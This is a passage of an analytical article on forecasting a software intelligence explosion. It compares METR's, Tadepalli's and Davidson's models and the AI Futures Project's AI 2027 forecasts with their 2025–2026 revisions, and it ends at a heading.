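Kwa meant the assumptions to be conservative, and together they rule out a software intelligence explosion. If compute and the human workforce stay fixed, then at high levels of automation the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(αv − β). In Kwa's ranges, α is at most 0.35 and v is at most 0.67, so αv is at most 0.23. Since β is at least 0.3, the exponent is always negative and growth slows. The enormous gains by 2035 depend on staff and compute that keep growing while AI takes over more of the work.

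### How smooth automation can look like a switch

Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and effective compute then grows by the same factor at each step. On METR's curve, a suitable factor raises the automated share from 50 per cent to 73, 88 and then 95 per cent. If automated tasks take no time, researchers at those four shares get 2, 3.7, 8.4 and 21 times as much done as they would without AI.

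Progress speeds up by less, because doubling the labour doesn't double the results. The table assumes that progress varies with the square root of labour. Its last column also assumes that each step would take a year without help from AI, that all progress comes from software, and that ideas don't get harder to find. For simplicity, the pace at the start of each step stays the same until the next step begins.

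| Share automated | Labour speed-up | Progress speed-up | Time to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.1 times | 1.07 times | 11.3 months |
| 27% | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 10.3 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 8.5 months |
| 73% | 3.7 times | 1.9 times | 6.2 months |
| 88% | 8.4 times | 2.9 times | 4.1 months |
| 95% | 21 times | 4.6 times | 2.6 months |

AI's share of the work takes about 22 months to rise from 12 to 50 per cent, while progress goes from 7 per cent faster than normal to 41 per cent faster. Over the next 19 months, progress reaches 4.6 times its normal pace. An outsider whose measurements were too noisy to detect a speed-up of less than 50 per cent would notice nothing until AI was doing about 56 per cent of the work. The feedback might then seem to have switched on, although it had been growing continuously.

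The speed-up depends on how much work is left for people. Automating the first half of research doubles the labour available for the rest. Going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it again, because it halves the remaining human work. A forecaster who looks only at the automated share will see its growth slow just as its effect on progress becomes largest.

How abrupt the change looks depends heavily on the square-root assumption. With an exponent of 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range for α, the last four stages in the table would multiply the speed of progress by only about 1.15, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8. That would look like a steady build-up even from outside.

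The smooth curve also depends on assuming that research consists of a very large number of small tasks, which AI learns one after another. If the last 5 per cent of the work were a single skill, such as choosing which experiments to run, labour would stay at 20 times its normal effect until AI acquired that skill, and would then jump. Yudkowsky and Christiano have long disagreed about whether to expect such jumps.

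### What late 2026 did to the 2032 date

Evidence from November 2026 makes 2032 look late. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

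In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) calculated that these figures imply a pace 1.7 times as fast because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. The writers all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers. This milestone differs slightly from 99 per cent automation, but Kwa intended his model to forecast something close to SAR.

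The new estimate also conflicts with how METR's February model links automation to progress. In that model, AI would have to do 78 per cent of research tasks to speed up algorithmic progress 1.7 times through automation alone, even with α at the top of Kwa's range. With an α of 0.2, it would have to do about 93 per cent. Kwa assumed the share was between 25 and 50 per cent in January.

A direct measure of the share is now available, although it doesn't match the model's definition. For Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, staff sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted them by the time people spend on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. Claude leads 26 per cent of that work, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. AI can also speed up work that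 a person leads, so this figure probably understates its contribution. Even so, if the 1.7 estimate is about right, research labour probably matters more than Kwa assumed. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and got an SAR date of late 2027, without allowing for any further speed-up from automation.

### Which tasks AI can do, and how cheaply

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In October 2026 Tadepalli published a model that separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from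 improvements in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

If chips and human staff are fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone let AI do its existing tasks with less compute, but people remain the bottleneck on the others. If only capability improves, the same chips have to be split among more tasks. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and chips that can do the work of another 1,000. The company never has more than the equivalent of 1,100 researchers, however many tasks AI can do, so its progress still slows as ideas get harder to find.

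Tadepalli turns this into two conditions:

growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort) > 1

The first ratio is r, measured by the cost of running AI. The second is new and includes σ, an elasticity between 0 and 1 that measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The easier it is to make up for missing work, the less the human bottleneck matters, and the more slowly the human share can shrink without stopping the acceleration.

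The same elasticity, σ, explains why forecasters who agree on how much AI can automate may still disagree widely about its effect. With unlimited AI labour, research output is proportional to 1/(1 − f) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). METR's February model sets σ at zero, so automating half the tasks at most doubles output. Tadepalli takes a σ of 0.61 from *GATE*, which raises the limit to about six times the original output. Davidson's best guess gives eight times.

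The ratio for efficiency is easier to estimate. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, giving the most weight to the cost of running models, and found that it fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07, just above the threshold.

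Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli inferred the shrinking human share from METR's time horizons. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46 per cent of that growth to better software. He combined this with data on how long skilled people took to complete METR's test tasks. He estimated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, which gives a capability ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold.

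Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. That number depends on the input ranges Tadepalli chose, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80 per cent of simulations, which is a more robust result. No simulation produced an explosion when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, but 85 per cent did when it was in the fastest fifth. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty, although time horizons get far more public attention than the cost of running AI.

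This means an r above 1 is no longer enough for an explosion, because people could still hold progress back. But an explosion doesn't require AI to do all the research. In Tadepalli's model, the human share never reaches zero, and an explosion is still possible if that share keeps shrinking fast enough.

METR's February model implies the opposite about capability. In Tadepalli's terms, its capability ratio is αv/β, which is below 0.8 throughout Kwa's parameter ranges. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two models treat experiments. Kwa attributes most research progress to compute and at most 35 per cent to labour, while Tadepalli counts only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute their experiments need. He acknowledges that this omits one of the largest possible obstacles.

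The inference from time horizons is also fragile, because it assumes that a task's length alone determines whether AI can do it. How easily the result can be checked may also matter. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts time horizons of years or decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check, but puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30 per cent. If tasks that are hard to check lag that far behind, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli's method suggests.

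### A threshold in r is not a date

In Kwa's model, AI automates 99 per cent of research but acceleration never becomes self-sustaining, while in Tadepalli's an explosion can happen even if AI never automates everything. The value of r and the date of full automation are separate, so a forecast needs to estimate both.

r could already be above 1, with little visible effect while people do most of the research. If AI took over all research with r at only 0.8, progress would probably still speed up sharply at first, because so much new labour would be added at once, and then slow down. A burst of progress after full automation would therefore be weak evidence that r is above 1.

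As automation advances, research effort responds more strongly to better algorithms, and the r needed for self-sustaining acceleration falls towards 1. The feedback might cross that threshold while people still do essential work. Nobody would notice at the time, because successive doublings of efficiency would only go from getting very slightly slower to getting very slightly faster. Growth in staff and compute would make the change even harder to see.

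A measured speed-up leaves the same question open. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings about Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Researchers can date a doubling in the pace of progress, but to find out whether the acceleration compounds, they would have to see the pace keep rising after allowing for growth in staff and chips.

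## How do AI 2027 and its successor models treat it?

The AI Futures Project has made numerical estimates of the self-improvement feedback since April 2025 and has revised them several times, so outsiders can check its assumptions against events. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who do much of its forecasting, became widely known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the team wrote the scenario because few existing ones followed AI development all the way through in a plausible way.

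Events in the scenario move faster than most of the team expected. Scott Alexander, who wrote up the story, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other members had later medians, some in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario".

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

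AI 2027's assumptions about feedback are in a companion paper, *Takeoff Forecast*. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and asked how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence with no increase in training compute.

A superhuman coder completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and the company has the resources to run 30 copies for each of its human researchers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all AI research, a stricter standard than the one in the team's later definition. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

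For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much faster algorithms would improve with AI of that level than without AI. A speed-up of 5 means a week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. They also estimated how long people alone, with a fixed stock of chips, would need to reach the next milestone.

| Milestone | Speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone | Median date |
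|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (but a 15% chance of no time at all) | 0.3 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | April 2028 |

The speed-up grows between milestones as well as at them. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolated it exponentially, so halfway through the work between a speed-up of 5 and one of 25 it is about 11. If H is the human-only time and the speed-up rises from m₁ to m₂, the calendar time is:

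H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The formula gives 0.4 years for the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The published median is slightly lower because the first superhuman coder may already be a SAR. For the 19 years of work between a SAR and a superintelligent AI researcher, the formula gives 0.3 years, an average speed-up of about 64 times. The next gap contains 95 years of work and takes about two months.

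Takeoff accelerates in this forecast because AI's speed-up of research grows faster than the amount of work required. From each gap between milestones to the next, the time humans alone would need rises about fivefold, while the average speed-up rises six to nine times. This conclusion is sensitive to the largest speed-ups. If the last two were 50 and 100 instead of 250 and 2,000, the last two gaps would take about 7 and 16 months instead of 4 and 2.

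The estimates are also very uncertain. The middle 80 per cent of the distribution for the time humans alone would need to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Which numbers were judgement?

Nearly all the inputs were judgements, and Kokotajlo and Lifland labelled many of them as guesses. For the superhuman coder, they assumed coding would be about 100 times faster, then asked how much that would help researchers who still had to wait for experiments. They guessed separate gains from concentrating chips on the most urgent project, running smaller experiments, wasting fewer of them and designing richer ones. They lowered the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share blind spots. The factors multiply to 5.8, which they rounded down to 5 and called "just a guess".

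A similar calculation for the SAR gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that was too high and relied on small surveys instead. The survey-based calculation starts with a company whose staff work 30 times as fast on the same chips, so each person has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. In a Slack poll, the median answer from six AI safety researchers was that a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 60 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that to 40 per cent for researchers at the leading companies, and extrapolated to 22 per cent for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22 per cent is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the company's best researcher, then roughly halved the result for lost diversity, which gave 26. A separate survey of five current or former AI company employees gave 24 after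 adjustments, and they settled on 25.

The higher speed-ups depend on estimates from eight of the forecasters' friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that "research taste" alone (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) would make a company of top researchers progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so its speed-up is ten times the SAR's. The calculation extrapolates from a few people's impressions of their colleagues to an AI well beyond any human.

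The 19 years come from a similar extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the field would have done about ten years' worth of research by the time AI matched a median company researcher, and that people would need five more years to reach a SAR, which increases the total by half. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the total must increase by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. If the first step took ten years, the same rule would give 60.

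These figures imply that the speed-up doubles about four times whenever total research effort doubles. That number is comparable to r, although r counts doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Davidson's latest estimate of r at the time was 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that efficiency data miss much of the benefit of new capabilities, because sometimes no amount of extra effort with the old method can match them. The world's best chess player, for example, could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson had doubled his estimate to allow for this, but they thought the adjustment should be larger. Their argument supports some upward adjustment, but they had no measurement showing how large it should be.

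The team also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for estimates. Four of them expected the step from superhuman coder to SAR to take 0.55 years, and three expected the next step to take a year. Both estimates are longer than the paper's 0.3 years but still imply very fast progress.

### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism concerns the companion model that forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) objected that the team presented a short story as a forecast based on rigorous modelling. The blogger also criticised the assumption that AI time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, however short the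 tasks that AI can do today.

According to titotal, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to change the write-up, but disagreed about method. Lifland released a revised model in June 2025, which titotal thought answered only a minority of the objections. The team still prefers the accelerating curve because it expects AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make AI's time horizon infinite. This reasoning supports the curve bending upwards at some point, but doesn't determine when.

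Other critics argued from Amdahl's law that the work AI can't accelerate would rule out such large speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI could also choose better experiments, so that each hour of the remaining work achieves more. They are right that a limit on how fast the same tasks can be done isn't a limit on progress. But speed-ups of 250 times or more then depend on AI's research taste becoming far better than the best human's. They thought better taste could eventually speed up progress a thousandfold or more, because they saw no sign of skill levelling off at the top of the human range.

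Two Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data, and that an explosion would improve efficiency less than tenfold before stalling. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that returns would probably stay well above 1. Eight months later, the median in their new model was much closer to Erdil and Barnett's position.

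### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the team's separate timeline and takeoff models with a single model in three stages. The same equations apply in all three stages, so the feedback builds up gradually instead of starting at a milestone.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecaster extends METR's trend in time horizons to the length that seems sufficient for that job. The model then adjusts the date for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for any tendency for horizons to become easier to extend as they get longer.

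A company with an Automated Coder can set up experiments very quickly, but someone still has to decide which ones to run. The second stage therefore tracks AI's research taste until it matches the best human researcher's, which makes the AI a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). This stage is short if coding AI already has good taste, if taste improves quickly, or if there are enough chips for experiments to use much of the extra coding labour.

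In the third stage, AI does all the research. Improvements in coding ability help less and less because experiments still need chips, so the team asks whether better taste alone could sustain the acceleration, a possibility it calls a "taste-only singularity". Better AI picks more valuable experiments, which lead to better AI, but ideas also get harder to find. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, as with λ and β in Jones's equation, but with the quality of AI researchers in place of their number.

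In the April 2025 forecast, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, using Lifland's median values and counting only improvements in taste, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations, and in 17 per cent they shorten at least as fast as in the old forecast. The team attributes most of the difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. It based that estimate on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures.

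Takeoff can still be fast in this model because the stock of chips grows and coding automation helps somewhat. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and 60 per cent within three. The model's own figures were 26 and 43 per cent. Lifland raised them mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, manufacturing and the wider economy.

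### Why the coding date moved five years

With Lifland's median values, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Compared with a slower version of the old model, the delay was about three and a quarter years.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
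| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Treating compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest item concerns the feedback itself, and part of it corrected a mistake. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in Jones's equation, which means that ideas never get harder to find. The team wrote that it hadn't noticed making this assumption.

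The other part was a lower estimate of how much AI would help on the way to full coding automation. The old method assumed that when AI was halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, its speed-up would be halfway to the superhuman coder's on a logarithmic scale. If the final speed-up is 5, AI at the halfway point makes software research about 2.2 times as fast. About half of the difference between the old and new estimates came from a bug in the interpolation that had raised the intermediate values further, and the rest came from the choice of method.

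The five-year delay came mostly from changes to the model, which the team acknowledged had altered its views more than new evidence had. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model despite a strong intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away. He expected the next year to bring little evidence about takeoff speed.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made enough concrete predictions for its team to grade it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July they corrected the figure to about 75 per cent, based on more data. By August the team gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures included and the averaging method.

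At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they put the takeoff later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The overall grade combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose to only 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, whereas the scenario predicted 85 per cent. Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of a central run of the 2025 model, but at two-thirds of the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

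AI's speed-up of software research, the measure closest to the feedback, was much further behind the scenario than the other measures. The team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario. These estimates were the team's own judgement, since nobody had measured the speed-up directly. An overall grade near 75 per cent was therefore weak evidence that the scenario had the feedback right.

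### Two updates in 2026

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing quickly with newer models, so the forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. After being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need at an 80 per cent success rate from three years to one. The main reasons for the update concerned how close AI was to automating coding and had little to do with what would happen afterwards.

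That large change in the required time horizon shows how little the trend could determine by itself. By August the team saw this as a serious weakness, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating when an Automated Coder would arrive. The team gave the most weight to coding uplift, which Kokotajlo had wanted to use in December but lacked data for. The simplest version extrapolates the excess of uplift over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as productive (an uplift of 2), that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

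The other new method extends the past relationship between ECI scores and the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold with every 15-point rise in score. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same person had chosen the inputs for each method, and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced those choices. The forecasters still disagreed, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

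Later criticism supports giving less weight to time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared *AI 2027* with data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

The August update also added a delay to the feedback loop. In earlier versions, a better algorithm helped with research as soon as someone found it. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training run a company must complete before it can use a better model, and this change made very fast takeoffs less likely. A new test of research taste had a smaller effect in the other direction, leading Lifland to raise by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

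### November 2026: the 1.7-fold speed-up

METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared less than three months later. The team used it to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up, which even Kokotajlo had considered very unlikely in his August forecast. That estimate put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The speed-up had previously been the measure furthest behind the scenario, so either the feedback had strengthened very quickly or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

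Lifland and colleagues then forecast the arrival of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it extends | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line, until AI's taste matches the best researcher's | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own reports of how much AI raises their productivity, on an exponential curve | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
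| Speed-up per ECI point | The growing speed-up that comes with each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson | Progress once a software intelligence explosion is under way | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Research taste has two dates because one calculation includes uncertainty about its parameters and the other doesn't. The speed-up per ECI point gives December if the staff reports are accurate, and July if AI had automated nothing important a year earlier.

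All the dates fall within about a year and a half of one another. They agree more closely than the team's August medians did, but most of the methods depend on METR's assessment or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in either would move several dates together. The extrapolations of taste, labour uplift and automation levels leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would bring their dates forward. Staff may also overestimate their own productivity gains, which would make the labour uplift date too early.

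The February 2027 result is the weakest of the six. The team obtained it by discarding every simulation that didn't reach a 1.7-fold speed-up, which left only runs that were very unlikely under the model. In a typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Selecting the fastest runs wouldn't correct the model if it missed the speed-up because its structure was wrong. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most runs that reach 1.7.

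All of this depends on METR's central estimate. The bottom of METR's range, with the same share attributed to AI, gives a speed-up of only about 1.2. If that were the true figure, the team's August forecasts would have looked much better.

### Where did the model go wrong?

Lifland and colleagues consider both wrong parameter values and faults in the model's structure as possible explanations, but they describe the analysis as highly preliminary and reach no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns how the model treats AI just short of an Automated Coder. In December 2025, the team had sharply reduced the speed-up it expected at that stage.

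The team was right to include diminishing returns in the December revision and to correct the bug. Its estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding is much less certain. If METR's estimate is correct, the team probably set its own too low, and its 2025 model was more accurate about the early feedback despite being worse constructed. An estimate that is too low could make the forecast poor even if the model handles diminishing returns correctly.

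Tadepalli (2026) questions whether AI caused so much of the acceleration, pointing out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Compute for experiments may therefore have grown faster than usual, in which case calculations that assume it stayed on trend would overstate AI's contribution. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Tadepalli finds that doubling the growth rate of this compute would speed up overall progress 1.24 times with no extra help from AI, leaving a factor of about 1.6 to explain. Tadepalli expects compute for experiments to have mattered about as much as AI's help, so each would account for a factor of roughly 1.4.

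Tadepalli also distrusts the staff reports behind the labour uplift method. If AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of headcount to keep the latest models. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher. But OpenAI's question compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, so that figure excludes any help GPT-5.2 already provided.

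In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two. He agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also thinks forecasters should have made a large part of this change months before METR's assessment, because AI companies were already reporting faster internal progress.

The forecast beyond a SAR has even less support. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that extending superhuman research skill to every other cognitive task would need about half as much progress as going from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher. The December model also converts research ability into general ability, using a method the team calls "very rough". Tadepalli observes that people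 who expect a slower takeoff usually dispute this step, because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research. METR studied only how AI speeds up research inside an AI company, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds.

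## How fast could progress go once AI research is fully automated?

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates after full automation, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast progress would be at the start and how far it could go. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated all three factors in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025). They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would deliver at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would deliver at least ten years' worth.

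Here, a year of progress means the progress AI made in a typical recent year from better software and more compute combined. AI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three such years, and from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in three more.

### The starting point

The simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies the company's research labour by 900. In the simulation, the company's stock of chips then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to understand what the AI is doing or check that it is safe. Davidson and Houlden consider this AI less capable than the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in *AI 2027*, because it matches the researchers it replaces rather than the company's best.

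"Software" means everything that improves AI apart from more compute, including algorithms, training data and tools. They measure it by how many AI researchers the company's chips could run. If an improvement makes each AI more capable, they count it as the number of extra copies that would have sped up research by the same amount. They assume that software, on this measure, had recently doubled every three months. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings.

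Tadepalli's objection that weak researchers can't always replace a strong one applies to this conversion too. Davidson argues that the conversion only has to work for small steps. If a slightly better researcher is worth three average ones, and each further step in ability helps by the same proportion, the model can chain the steps together. Nobody has data on whether the proportion stays the same above the human range.

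The rest of the model is a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

As before, each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. The new parameter, p, measures diminishing returns to parallel labour. Doubling the amount of labour multiplies the pace of research by 2^p, so if p is 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research about 1.23 times as fast. After each doubling of software, the model lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software can improve no further.

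### Where the four inputs come from

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–24 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years' worth of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Estimates of the initial speed-up in software progress range from tenfold to 28-fold. Five AI researchers, asked directly, gave an average estimate of fivefold for overall AI progress, equivalent to tenfold for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of gain separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up for software. A calculation based on *AI 2027*'s poll about working with less compute gave 21-fold. A standard economic formula gave 15-fold, from multiplying a 2.8-fold gain for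 having 30 times as many researchers by a 5.5-fold gain for having them think 30 times as fast.

The median of 8 is lower than all four estimates. Davidson and Houlden chose it partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements. Even so, the estimates rely on a handful of people, and the formula assumes that labour accounts for half of software progress. METR's February 2026 model puts labour's share between 12 and 35 per cent. At 20 per cent, the same formula gives a speed-up of only 3.

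The median for r is 1.2. It is based on the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with large upward and downward adjustments that nearly cancel out. The median for p is 0.3, which is a stepping-on-toes exponent of 0.6 multiplied by labour's share of one half. The last input, the distance to the limits of software, has the weakest support.

### How far away are the limits?

Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI to automate AI research will take about 10^28 operations to train, roughly 10,000 times the 10^24 used in a person's learning. They allow for a ratio anywhere from 100 to 1 million.

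They then ask how much better than human learning a system could be.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person takes in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only from relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
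| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of between 10^4 and 10^14. Davidson and Houlden found the top figure extreme and suspected some double counting, so they cut it to 10^10. If the gap between AI and human learning is included, software could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16. Effective compute had recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

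Most entries in the table are guesses, but a calculation supports the first. Language models train most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). The brain has about 10^14 synapses, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it takes in only about a billion in 30 years. If brains followed the same rule as language models, a model could match a brain with about 30,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden point out that brains may follow a quite different rule.

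Past efficiency gains give some reason to doubt the forecast. The largest well-documented gain in training efficiency that the forecasters cite is a hundredfold over three years, for reaching GPT-2's performance. However, that figure measures how much less compute developers need to reach an old level of performance. The forecast depends on how much better a model can get with the same compute, and there may be more room for improvement there.

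Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 12 orders of magnitude for software. It takes the gains beyond the brain from Davidson and Houlden, so it doesn't independently confirm their estimate. It also estimates the limits on hardware. Today's type of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and chips near the thermodynamic limit for ordinary computing could be several million times more efficient. Chip production could grow by a factor of about 300,000 using solar power collected on Earth. An intelligence explosion that ran out of software improvements could therefore continue more slowly through hardware improvements.

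### Which input matters most?

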